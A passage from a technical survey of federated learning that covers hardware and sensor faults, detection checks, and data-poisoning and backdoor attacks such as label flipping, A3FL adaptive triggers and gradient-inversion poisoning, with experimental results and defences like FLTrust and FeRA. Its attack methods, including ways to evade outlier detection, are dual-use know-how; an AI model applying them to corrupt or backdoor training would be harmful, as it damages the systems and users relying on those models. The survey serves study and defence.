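Shared faults can also make a robust aggregation rule fail. Suppose six of the ten clients in the example have faulty sensors. If three read 0.1 too high and three read 0.1 too low, the mean and the median both give 0.5, the right answer. If one firmware bug makes all six read 0.1 too high, the mean gives 0.56 and the median gives 0.6. The median does worse because most clients now have the same error, so the median discards the four correct readings.

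*SiliFuzz* (2021), a system for finding processor defects, distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which affect every chip of a given design. It runs the same test programs on many cores and compares the results. This easily finds a chip with an electrical defect, but cores that share a logic bug give the same wrong answer, so the comparison misses the bug unless it includes another design.

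An attacker usually has to take over or fake clients one at a time. But a software update can reach every phone within days, so a bug in it can push the corruption level past one half. The operator then has to find and fix the bug.

### From data centres to phones

The effects of a flipped bit should carry over to phones wherever they use the same number formats, but the rate of flips may differ. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that silent corruption interrupted the training of Llama 3, a large language model, six times in 54 days on about 16,000 processors, or once per 144,000 processor-days. If 1,000 phones each train for three minutes in each of 1,000 rounds, the total is about 2,100 phone-days, so at Meta's rate about one training run in 70 would have such an incident. This estimate could easily be too low, because Meta counted only faults that interrupted the job, and data centres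 test their hardware more thoroughly than phone owners do. *FRL-FI* also notes that error rates in some small-device memory can rise above 1% as manufacturers reduce the supply voltage.

The effect of a fault also depends on how training combines the machines' work. In a data centre, the machines combine their gradients after every step. Altenbernd and colleagues point out, without testing it, that one machine with a huge gradient could make a whole step worthless because of clipping. This common safeguard shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit τ by multiplying it by τ divided by its length. If the combined gradient's length overflows to infinity, this factor is zero, and the work of every machine in that step is lost. A federated server that clips each client's update separately would lose only the faulty client's work. But a federated client takes many steps before anyone can compare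 its result with others, so an early error has time to spread through its parameters.

Sensor and preprocessing faults are probably the larger problem on phones, which train on whatever their cameras, microphones and owners produce.

### Checks that work because nobody is evading them

A **range check** rejects impossible values, such as NaN, infinity or a label outside the permitted range. It takes almost no compute and catches overflow and most flips of high exponent bits. Under secure aggregation the check has to run on the client, which is good enough for faults, but someone who can replace the training program can also remove the check. A range check does not catch a sensor that reads 0.6 when the true value is 0.5, because both values are plausible.

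Scaling gradients can make bit flips less harmful. Xia and colleagues multiply the loss by a power of two during training, which multiplies the gradients by the same factor and sets more of their exponent bits to 1. For example, multiplying a gradient of 0.1 by 16 gives 1.6, whose exponent is 01111111. A flip in any of the seven lower exponent bits then shrinks the value, and a flip in the top bit turns it into NaN, which a range check catches.

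A **checksum** is a short number computed from a message, which the receiver can recompute to detect damage in transmission or storage. It doesn't detect calculation errors made before the client computed it, and an attacker can attach a correct checksum to a false update. Engineers have extended checksums to the multiplication of large tables of numbers, but Ma and colleagues found that this version did not reliably detect the errors on their faulty machines.

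**Recomputation** repeats a calculation and compares the results. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a training step only when the parameters suddenly change by an unusual amount. In their tests, this brought the loss back to its fault-free level and slowed training by about 1%, although they switched the fault off during the repeat. Xia and colleagues always repeat the small part of the calculation whose faults do the most lasting damage. They also compare each machine with the median of the others, and their whole system adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

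These methods need to be adapted for federated learning. Repeating a computation on the same core does not catch a permanent defect. The faulty core at Facebook gave the same wrong answer, 0, every time. Ma and colleagues suggest repeating some of the work on a second machine with the same inputs, but a phone's data cannot leave the phone, so the phone has to repeat the work on another of its own cores. Comparing a machine with the median of the others is also less reliable when clients hold different kinds of data.

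A **device test** avoids the privacy problem because it uses public data. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study runs a short training job on each machine and compares the result with a stored correct answer. A phone could do the same before joining a training round. Rounding differs slightly between chips, so each chip type would need its own reference answer, or the comparison would need some tolerance. The test can still miss a faulty chip that happens to get the right answer, or an attacker who deliberately passes and cheats afterwards.

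**Noise-tolerant losses** deal with honest labelling mistakes. The usual loss for classification is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the stored label. If the label is wrong and p is 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and it has no upper limit as p falls. The alternative 1 − p never exceeds 1. Suppose there are K classes and a share q of the labels has changed to some other class at random. With p now standing for the probability of the true class, the average loss is

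q + (1 − qK/(K − 1)) × (1 − p)

For ten classes and q = 0.2, this is about 0.2 + 0.78 × (1 − p). The constants do not depend on the model, so the parameters that minimise the loss on clean labels also minimise it on noisy ones, as long as q is below (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 here. However, the model learns slowly, because the loss produces only a small gradient when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The protection also fails if the mistakes are one-sided, as with the wolves.

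Other methods have the server look for faulty clients. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024) uses the length of the clients' gradients in the first round to identify noisy data, then gives those clients less weight. This test would miss a sensor that begins to drift later or an attacker who behaves well in the first round. *FedDebug* (2023) runs the clients' models on the same inputs and looks for one that behaves differently from the rest. This requires access to each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents.

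### Finding a bug without seeing the data

The best remedy for a fault is to fix its cause, but an engineer who cannot look at the data may not know what to fix. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) proposed using federated learning to train a generative model, so that engineers can look at artificial examples similar to the training data instead. To keep the model from reproducing anyone's actual data, they apply differential privacy, which limits how much any one user can affect the result. They clip each user's update and add random noise to the combined update.

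Their first test used a keyboard model trained on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. The team added a bug that joined the first two words in 10% of sentences, so that "Good day" became a single unknown word. An engineer would see the number of unknown words rise but not why. The team therefore trained a second model only on unknown words and had it generate some. Without the bug, its most probable words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug, they were "i have" and "i am", whose spaces show that separate words were being joined.

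In the second test, a hypothetical banking app reads handwriting on cheques. A software update inverts black and white in the images on half of the phones, and the app starts to misread them. The fault affects a finished model, but the same bug during training would corrupt half of the updates. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on phones where the app read well and another on phones where it read badly. Comparing the generated images made the inversion obvious, even though the images were crude. The bug is realistic because two widely used handwriting datasets store black and white in opposite ways.

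The simulation in the second test used only ten phones per round, too few for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The team calculated that using 1,000 phones per round, out of two million, would provide reasonable protection with the same image quality. They left open whether the method works when a bug affects only a small part of the data. It is therefore best suited to shared faults, which robust aggregation handles worst.

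### When a fault looks like an attack

It is often impossible to tell from a single update whether a fault or an attack caused it, because a stuck sensor and a static poisoner can produce identical updates. Computation faults can be just as hard to tell from attacks. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) assumes that clients are "honest-but-faulty" and can return any list of numbers, as an update poisoner can. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) tests random noise and reversed updates, both common attacks, as examples of malfunctioning clients.

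Observing a client repeatedly helps identify the kind of corruption. An error from a chance bit flip disappears when the client repeats the step, but an error from a stuck sensor recurs. A stuck sensor also differs from an adaptive poisoner, which changes its data in response to the global model.

The server can detect shared faults by comparing groups of devices. Suppose honest phones' values vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one firmware version adds 0.1. This shift is too small to detect on a single phone. But if the server averages 1,000 phones with the new version and 1,000 with the old one, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009, so a gap of 0.1 is clear. The server can make this comparison under secure aggregation by running a separate sum for each version. If the gap appeared when the new version came out and disappears when engineers withdraw it, a bug is the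 likely cause.

Following one client over time is possible in cross-silo training but seldom possible when the clients are phones. Even a long record cannot prove that a client is honest, because an attacker can imitate a fault. An attacker imitating a stuck sensor has to keep sending the same false reading, but can choose the most harmful reading that a real sensor might produce.

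## What can an attacker do with data poisoned before training starts?

A static data poisoner's false dataset stays fixed, but the updates that honest training produces from it change each round because they also depend on the current global model. A client whose data labels dogs as "cat" sends a large update when the global model recognises dogs, and a very small one when the model already classifies them as cats. The attacker cannot scale up the update before the client sends it.

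### Ways to poison a dataset

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. The attacker may relabel one class as another, such as dogs as cats, or scramble the labels of all classes. This requires no technical skill or knowledge of the model.

Sample poisoning alters the inputs or inserts new ones. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif define it in *FedNIA* (2025) as adding a disturbance Δx to each example with probability γ while keeping its label, so γ = 0.2 alters about a fifth of the data.

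To plant a backdoor, the attacker usually adds a trigger ε to an input x and stores x + ε with a new label, the one the trigger should produce. The client's other examples can stay correct, so the model still learns its normal task.

### Why a poisoned example has limited force

In the earlier example with ten clients and one number, a poisoner who could choose any label could store −54.5 and move the model to −5. This is impossible in classification, because each label must be one of K classes.

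Softmax regression, a simple classifier that reduces to logistic regression when K is 2, computes a score for each class from the input x and converts the scores into probabilities p₁ to p_K. With the usual loss, −ln p_y, where y is the stored label, the gradient for the weights of class k is

(pₖ − 1) x if k is the stored label, and pₖ x otherwise.

The absolute values of the K multipliers add up to 2(1 − p_y), which is at most 2. The gradient is therefore at most twice as long as x, whatever the label and the model. A 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28, so its gradient has a length of at most 56. If a client takes s local steps with learning rate η, its update is at most 2sη times as long as its longest input.

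Within that limit, flipping a label can make the gradient much longer. Suppose the model gives a picture of a dog the probabilities 0.9 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for horse. With the correct label, the multipliers are −0.1, 0.08 and 0.02. With the label "cat", they are 0.9, −0.92 and 0.02, which makes the gradient about ten times as long. The more confident the model is that the picture shows a dog, the longer the gradient from the wrong label, up to the limit.

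The argument fails if input values have no limit. If the program accepts a pixel value of one million, a single inserted picture can produce a gradient in the millions. In a neural network with several layers, the gradient also depends on the weights of the other layers, so the simple bound no longer applies. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved the bound for softmax regression in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They also measured the effect of flipped labels in small neural networks and found that it stayed limited there too.

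### What label flipping and backdoors achieved

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues measured the effect of label flipping in an early paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, evenly among 50 clients, and the server drew five clients in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats. Recall for dogs, the share of dog pictures that the finished model recognised, fell by 8 percentage points when 10% of the clients were malicious, by 25 points at 20% and by 50 points at 30%. At 40% it reached zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, since dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures.

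A recall of zero is surprising, because 60% of the dogs in the training data still had the right label. One reason may be that dogs and cats look alike. One-sided errors change the decision on ambiguous pictures, as with the mislabelled wolves. With 40% of the dogs relabelled, "dog" remains the likelier label only for pictures that show a dog with a probability above 5/6. Malicious clients also form a majority of the five by chance in about 31% of rounds, which helps the attacker. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because planes relabelled as birds lost even more recall at 40% (73 points). The model trained without poisoning had mistaken only 16 planes for birds, compared with 200 dogs for cats.

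When clients hold different kinds of data, the share of malicious clients can be a poor predictor of the damage they do. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a model to recognise simple drawings, then had ten clients with uneven collections of drawings retrain its last layer for 50 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts.

| Malicious clients | Share of total weight | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts |
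|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Five malicious clients with half of the total weight had no effect, while a different group of three did some damage because they happened to hold most of the circles. The corruption level does not reflect this difference because it is based on all of a client's data, including the classes that the attacker does not change.

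Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a backdoor. The malicious clients put a white 32-pixel pattern in the corner of a fifth of their drawings and labelled those drawings "donut". The finished model then classified 21.9% of other drawings with the pattern as donuts when three clients were malicious, 31.3% when five were, and 54.7% when all ten were, compared with 0.4% without an attack. Accuracy on normal drawings fell by at most 0.8 points. The backdoor was still getting stronger when training ended, and it might have worked faster if the clients could have retrained the whole network. The experiment was small, with one run per setting.

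### Why the effect depends on who takes part

In the ten-client example, a static poisoner with the label −1 holds the model at 0.35 instead of 0.5. If the poisoner leaves, the nine honest clients move the model back toward 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.015 in 22 rounds. If the poisoner instead takes part in every second round, the model hovers around 0.425, halfway between 0.35 and 0.5.

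Tolpegin and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. When the malicious clients stopped after round 75, recall soon recovered and the final model was about as good as one trained without poisoning, although a few runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. When the malicious clients started at round 75, recall swung up and down depending on how many of them the server happened to select.

The last round mattered most. With 10% of the clients malicious, final recall for dogs averaged 57.5% if the last round included at least one of them and 73.1% if it included none. A random draw of five from 50 clients includes at least one of the five malicious ones about 42% of the time, so the final model's quality depended partly on chance. An attacker can raise that chance by keeping devices available when honest ones are not, for example by plugging in phones during the day.

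A backdoor may fade more slowly than the effect of a flipped label. Honest clients have correctly labeled pictures of dogs, so their training corrects the errors caused by flipped dog labels. They have few or no pictures with the attacker's trigger, so their training does less to remove the backdoor directly. The drawing experiment doesn't test this because its malicious clients took part in every round.

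### When the plain mean beats robust rules

Robust aggregation rules protect against updates of any size. Label poisoning cannot produce updates of any size, so Peng and colleagues asked whether robust rules are still worth using against it. In their setting, every client computes a gradient from one random example per round, blends it into a running average of its earlier gradients and sends the result to the server. Poisoned clients do exactly the same, except that any share of their labels may be false. The analysis assumes that

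- the average loss of the honest clients cannot fall without limit
- the gradient of this loss changes smoothly as the parameters change
- no honest client's gradient is further than ξ from the honest average
- the gradients of single examples vary around their client's average with a variance of at most σ²
- no poisoned client's gradient is further than A from the honest average

ξ measures heterogeneity, and A measures how far poisoning can distort a client's gradient. For softmax regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input of any client.

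They measure the learning error by the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' loss, averaged over the rounds. It would be zero at a model that no small step could improve. Part of the error shrinks as training goes on. The part that remains is at most of the order of

- ρ²A² for the mean
- c²ξ² for a robust rule

Here ρ is the corruption level, with all clients weighted equally. The robust rule's output is at most c times as far from the honest average as the farthest honest update is, so a smaller c means a better rule. No rule can have a c below the smaller of ρ/(1 − 2ρ) and 1, and no rule can give such a guarantee if half or more of the clients are corrupted.

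Peng and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that treats all clients alike cannot guarantee an error below the order of ρ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². They construct two situations in which the server receives the same losses but different clients are honest. The algorithm must produce the same model in both, and that model is wrong in at least one.

When A is at most of order ξ, the mean reaches this limit for every ρ. The table compares the mean with three robust rules. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, centred clipping shortens updates too far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the mean. The numerical columns ignore constant factors, so they show how fast the guarantees worsen but don't predict the errors in practice.

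| Rule | Order of remaining error | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ρ²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | ρ²ξ² / (1 − 2ρ)² | 0.016 ξ² | 0.56 ξ² |
| FABA | ρ²ξ² / (1 − 3ρ)² | 0.020 ξ² | 9 ξ² |
| Centred clipping | ρξ² | 0.1 ξ² | 0.3 ξ² |

Heterogeneity reverses the usual ranking because robust rules also suppress unusual honest clients, such as the children's hospital. Suppose that of the nine honest clients in the one-number example, six hold the label 1 and three hold −1. Their average is 0.33. A poisoner with the label −1 moves the mean to 0.2, an error of 0.13. The median is 1 with or without the poisoner, an error of 0.67, because it ignores the honest minority. In the original example, where the nine honest clients agreed, the median did better than the mean.

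The experiments used ten clients, one of which was poisoned and relabelled each handwritten digit b as 9 − b. With evenly divided data and softmax regression, the mean was clearly the least accurate aggregation rule. When each client held only one digit, every rule lost accuracy, and the mean was the most accurate. The poisoned client then held all the training examples of its digit, so the model could not have learned that digit from the other clients under any rule.

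A further test, with a small neural network trained on the digits, covers the cases in between by varying both the heterogeneity and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. A smaller β means more uneven data, and the figures are accuracies in per cent. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, sorts the clients' gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

| β | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
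|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 78.7 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

With the most uneven data, the trimmed mean reached only 80.1% even when nobody flipped a label, so most of its disadvantage came from discarding information from honest clients. However, LFighter beat the plain mean by more than 10 points at β = 0.1, and again at β = 0.03 with all labels flipped.

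The theorem covers label poisoning because false labels keep A limited. An update poisoner can make A as large as they like, which makes the mean's guarantee worthless. The mean's advantage over robust rules also requires honest clients to differ from one another about as much as poisoned clients differ from honest ones. The analysis assumes one gradient per round, whereas clients in federated averaging take many local steps.

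Results on less uneven data favour robust rules. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) had 40% of 100 clients swap digits in pairs, such as 0 with 1, and train for three passes over their data per round. On mildly uneven data, accuracy averaged over all of training was 54.0% with the mean and 95.7% with the median. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 pictures, the median again beat the mean, by 63.9% to 47.2%, but Multi-Krum, a robust rule that keeps only updates close to their neighbours, reached only 32.9%.

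*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the comparison to clients that exchange updates directly, without a server. There too, robust rules did not consistently beat a weighted mean.

### Defences that act on the data

If honest clients differ a lot and the attacker can only change data, discarding outliers may do more harm than good. Limiting how much each client contributes and making training less sensitive to false labels may work better.

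Federated averaging usually weights clients by their number of examples, so an attacker can gain influence by inventing examples. Suppose 99 honest clients hold 100 examples each and the attacker stores 10,000, which gives the attacker just over half of the total weight. If the program uses at most 200 examples per client, the attacker's share falls to 2%. The cap also limits the number of local steps, but it reduces the contribution of honest clients with a lot of data.

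Labels are harder to check, because the server cannot see them. Rahman and colleagues run the check on the client, where a protected program tests the global model on the client's own data and reports the accuracy. Clients that score below average lose weight, and the server excludes those whose weight is too low in six rounds. In the test with swapped digits on uneven data, this method averaged 96.8%. It assumes the attacker cannot alter the program or its report, which holds by definition for an attacker who only poisons data. However, it can exclude an honest client with unusual data, and it may miss an attacker who flips only some labels.

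Noise-tolerant losses reduce the influence of flipped labels on training. With the loss 1 − p, the mislabelled dog from the earlier example has the multipliers 0.072, −0.074 and 0.002 instead of 0.9, −0.92 and 0.02, so it now pushes the model slightly less than a correctly labelled dog does. This removes the extra influence that flipped labels have when the model is confident, but it cannot help once most dogs are labelled "cat".

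These defences seem weaker against backdoors. The cap should still help, since the backdoor in the drawing experiment grew stronger as the share of triggered drawings in the combined data increased. The accuracy check is easier to evade. If an attacker puts the trigger on 2% of a client's pictures, the reported accuracy drops by about 2 points at first, and the gap closes as the model learns the backdoor. The penalty depends on the square of the gap, so a 2-point gap reduces the client's weight by only a hundredth as much as a 20-point gap. A noise-tolerant loss would probably slow the backdoor, because the model initially gives the false label a low probability. But the model could still learn the backdoor eventually, because few correctly labelled examples contain the trigger.

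Looking for outliers is also unreliable because a backdoored client trains mostly on correct data, so most of its update resembles an honest one. Hallaji and colleagues warn that detecting anomalous updates works against untargeted attacks but may miss targeted ones. They propose feeding random noise into each client's model and looking for unusual activity inside it, which requires the server to see the models individually.

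Comparing updates with a trusted one worked better in the drawing experiment. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust, in which the server computes its own update from clean data, here 1,000 drawings. The server scales all updates to the same length and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. FLTrust never fully excluded a malicious client, and with five the backdoor was still slowly getting stronger at the end. The server also needs clean, representative data and access to individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

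## What does an attacker gain by seeing the current global model?

A static poisoner's false labels lose their effect once the model has learned them, and the attacker cannot replace them. An adaptive poisoner sees each global model the client receives and can choose new data to suit it. Pillutla and colleagues allow the attacker to run any code on the model before local training starts, so the attacker may use a lot of computation to choose the data.

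### What successive models reveal

The difference between two successive global models contains information about every client that took part. In the example with ten clients and one number, suppose the model stands at 0.6 and client ten trains on the label −1. The next model is 0.575. The learning rate is 0.1, so the mean gradient was 0.25 and the ten gradients added up to 2.5. Client ten contributed 1.6 of this, which leaves 0.9 for the other nine, or 0.1 each on average. Their average label is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. An adaptive poisoner can calculate this figure after a single round, while a static one had to know it in advance to reach a chosen target. The counter-gradient attack, which steers a model towards a chosen target, uses the same subtraction.

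Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the calculation uses only the global models that the server sends to clients. In real training the result is less exact, since clients train on random batches and the attacker may not know how many clients took part. A phone that trains only once sees a single global model, so it cannot compute the difference between two.

The attacker can also use the current model to work out which false data would do the most damage. A false label changes the model most when the model is confident of the right answer, so an adaptive poisoner can stop using dog pictures that the model already classifies as cats and relabel ones that it still classifies correctly. The attacker can then check whether the attack is working. If a backdoor fades because honest clients keep training, the attacker can change the trigger or add it to more pictures.

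All of this amounts to solving one problem in each round. Let uₜ be what the attacker would return in round t if they could return anything. Because the client has to train honestly, the attacker looks for the data that come closest to producing uₜ:

D″(wₜ) = the D in F that minimises ‖Φ(wₜ, H; D) − uₜ‖

F is the set of datasets that the training program accepts, and the bars stand for distance. The best D changes whenever wₜ changes, even if the attacker's aim stays the same.

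### Turning a wanted gradient into data

For simple models, the attacker can solve this problem by hand. For example, if a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has the loss ½(prediction − y)², the gradient from one example is (prediction − y) × (x₁, x₂). An attacker who wants the gradient (0.75, 1) while both weights are 0 can use the input (0.75, 1) with the label −1. Once the weights have moved to (0.8, 0), the prediction for that input is 0.6, so the attacker needs the label −0.4 to get the same gradient.

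Poisoned data cannot produce every gradient. If inputs cannot be negative, no single example gives the gradient (1, −1), because the gradient's entries have opposite signs. While both weights are 0, the input (1, 0) with label −1 and the input (0, 1) with label 1 have an average gradient of (0.5, −0.5), which has the same direction as (1, −1) but half the length.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, did the same for neural networks, where the attacker has to search for suitable data. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10. Each picture has only 3,072 numbers, so an attacker can match most gradients only roughly. Before every training step, the attacker computed a harmful gradient and adjusted the pixels of some poisoned pictures until their gradient came close to it, keeping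 every pixel within the normal range. The attacker knew the model and the aggregation rule but not the honest examples in the current batch, so it estimated the honest gradients from a separate set of similar pictures.

The team tried three harmful gradients:

- "Gradient ascent" reverses the average gradient, so that training raises the loss.
- "Orthogonal gradient" turns the average at right angles to the honest one, which should stall training.
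- "Little is enough" moves each entry of the honest average by a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the result still looks much like an honest gradient.

Only the last of these did serious damage when 1% of the data were poisoned. The table compares sending this gradient directly, as an update poisoner could, with training on pictures built to imitate it. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

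| Training method | Poisoned share | Accuracy when the attacker sends the gradient | Result when the attacker supplies pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps, mean | 1% | 10.2% | Training collapsed in three of four runs |
| Plain gradient steps, Multi-Krum | 5% | 15.0% | Accuracy fell sharply |
| Adam, mean | 20% | 10.2% | 62.1%, reached after 22 passes over the data |

Adam, a widely used training method, rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, which prevents very abrupt steps. Without an attack, training with Adam reached 67.1% after four passes, so the poisoned pictures mainly slowed it down. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning can be as destructive as sending false gradients but succeeds less often.

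Multi-Krum failed because it could not separate the poisoned pictures' gradients from honest ones. At a poisoned share of 5%, it accepted 91% of the pictures built for "little is enough" and almost none of those built for gradient ascent. Pictures that passed the filter did not always cause damage. The attack also became weaker when the poisoned pictures could differ only very slightly from real ones.

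The experiment gave the attacker more feedback than federated averaging would, because the attacker saw the parameters before every step. In federated averaging, a client receives the global model once per round and then takes many local steps. Pictures that produce the gradient the attacker wants at the first step may produce a different one at the tenth. An attacker who knows the training program could simulate the whole round and choose pictures for their combined effect, but this search would take much more computation, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test it.

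### Triggers that follow the model

Planting a backdoor takes a weaker attack than wrecking the model. Seeing the current global model lets the attacker choose a trigger that the model already slightly confuses with the target class, so training has less to change.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, added a forecast. The attacker cannot know how the global model will change, so A3FL prepares for a particularly bad case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. In each round, the attacker first makes a copy w′ₜ of the global model and trains it to classify triggered pictures correctly. The attacker then looks for the trigger δ that minimises

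ℓ(wₜ; x ⊕ δ, y*) + λ ℓ(w′ₜ; x ⊕ δ, y*)

averaged over the client's pictures. Here x ⊕ δ is a picture with the trigger on it, y* is the label that the attacker wants, and λ sets the importance of the forecast. The resulting trigger has to work on the present model and on one that has learned to resist it. In practice the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the copy.

Zhang and colleagues also let their attacker manipulate updates, but the attacker can follow their procedure without doing so. The corrupted client puts the trigger on a quarter of its pictures and trains with the same settings as an honest client, so the attack fits the definition of adaptive data poisoning.

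The A3FL experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which the server drew ten per round. The attacker could act only from round 1,900 to round 2,000. With one corrupted client and a server that scaled down overly large updates, A3FL caused 99.75% of test pictures containing the trigger to receive the attacker's label, compared with 13.9% for the best of four earlier attacks. With five corrupted clients, A3FL still worked on more than 80% of triggered pictures 1,000 rounds after the attack had stopped, while all the other attacks soon fell below 50%. This goes against the expectation that honest training soon removes a backdoor.

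It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from reading the model. Two of the four earlier attacks, F3BA and CerP, also optimise their triggers during training, yet they did far worse than A3FL. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict limits these attacks place on how far the local model may move. They also tested A3FL without its forecast. With 20 corrupted clients and the plain mean, the backdoor worked on 69.0% of triggered pictures after 1,000 further rounds, compared with 84.7% for the full method. Both versions read the current model, so this test measures only the value of the forecast. A fairer comparison would include a static poisoner who optimises a trigger only once, on a model trained on the client's own data.

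Feedback is also less useful while the model changes quickly. When the attack began in the first round and only one or two clients were corrupted, every method did worse than it had late in training.

Later attacks use the current global model to design their triggers. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single trigger with a generator that fits the pattern to each picture and keeps adapting to the global model. *SPA* (2025) uses the current model to find a trigger whose internal features resemble those of the target class. According to the paper, a model learns a fixed trigger as a separate task that conflicts with the normal features of the class, and updates from honest clients gradually erase this task.

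A triggered picture still differs from real members of the target class even when the trigger is adapted to the model, and a defence can exploit the difference. *Defending the Edge* (2025) introduces FeRA, which looks for clients whose models' internal responses to inputs vary unusually little. Against A3FL, FeRA cut the backdoor's success rate from 92.47% to 1.26%, while two older defences left it at about 92%. But that version of A3FL was not designed to evade FeRA, and an attacker who knew of the defence could add a term for it to the formula above.

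### Letting the model guide a generator

An attacker may lack examples of the class they want to corrupt. A bank that never handles foreign cheques, for example, has none to mislabel. The global model can help, because it has learned from clients that have such examples.

A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial pictures, and a discriminator classifies pictures as real or artificial. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, PoisonGAN, that uses the global model as the discriminator throughout training. The attacker then gives the generator's pictures false labels. The global model becomes a better discriminator as it improves, so the generator's pictures should improve too.

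The generator supplies the attacker with training examples but does not give any single example more influence. If the training program accepts only normal pixel values, the limit on a mislabelled picture's gradient is the same whether the picture is real or generated. A large set of generated examples may also be easier to detect than a set of real ones. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a defence that uses the consistency of a generator's output, which it detects indirectly by examining clients' models.

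### What theory says about feedback

Gradient inversion may produce pictures that no honest client would hold. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, asked what an attacker can achieve with data that stay close to honest data. The attacker corrupts k of m clients. Whenever one of these has to supply an example, the attacker may shift the distribution it comes from by at most p, which roughly means that a share 1 − p of the client's examples stays honest. Suppose that honest training has a probability μ of ending in some bad result, such as a model that misclassifies one particular picture. The attacker can then raise this probability to

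μ^(1 − kp/m)

If μ is 1% and the attacker fully controls half of the clients, the probability rises to 10%. It rises to 1.6% if the attacker fully controls one client in ten, or has half of the clients but can change only a fifth of each one's data, because kp/m is 0.1 in both cases.

In the attack behind this theorem, the attacker draws an example on a corrupted client's turn. The example has its correct label and is one that an honest client might have supplied. The attacker then simulates the rest of training with it, submits it if the simulation ends in the bad result, and draws another if not.

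Seeing the current model helps an attacker because the effect of an example can depend on what came before it. Suppose three clients take turns sending 0 or 1 at random, and the result is bad if the sum is odd. If the third client is corrupted but cannot see the other two values, the probability of a bad result stays at one half whatever it sends. If it can see their sum, it can guarantee a bad result.

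Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need to see other clients' updates, only their effect on the shared model, so the attack would still work under secure aggregation. The attacker does need a way to draw examples like those of the other clients, and a lot of computing. If μ is 1%, the attacker has to simulate about 100 complete training runs on average to choose the first example. The theorem does not help an attacker whose desired result could never happen by chance, and it does not prove that a static poisoner must do worse in general.

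Statisticians use "adaptive" in another sense. They call an adversary oblivious if it corrupts the distribution before anyone draws a sample, and adaptive if it sees the sample before corrupting it. For example, an oblivious adversary might mix 5% of false values into a population of heights, while an adaptive one looks at the 100 people in the sample and replaces the five tallest. Both act before the statistician computes anything, so neither gets feedback from the result. A static data poisoner who looks through a client's pictures and relabels the most ambiguous ones is adaptive in the statisticians' sense. A proof that seeing the sample adds little power would therefore not establish how much an attacker gains from seeing the model.

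Cryptographers use "static" and "adaptive" in a third sense, to describe when the attacker chooses whom to corrupt. Mahloujifar and colleagues call their attack static in this sense because the attacker picks the k clients at the start, even though the false data depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Does this kind of attacker exist?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that only two kinds of poisoning matter for federated learning in production: poisoning data in advance without access to the model, and manipulating updates directly while seeing the model during training. This excludes adaptive data poisoning, in which the attacker sees the model but poisons only data.

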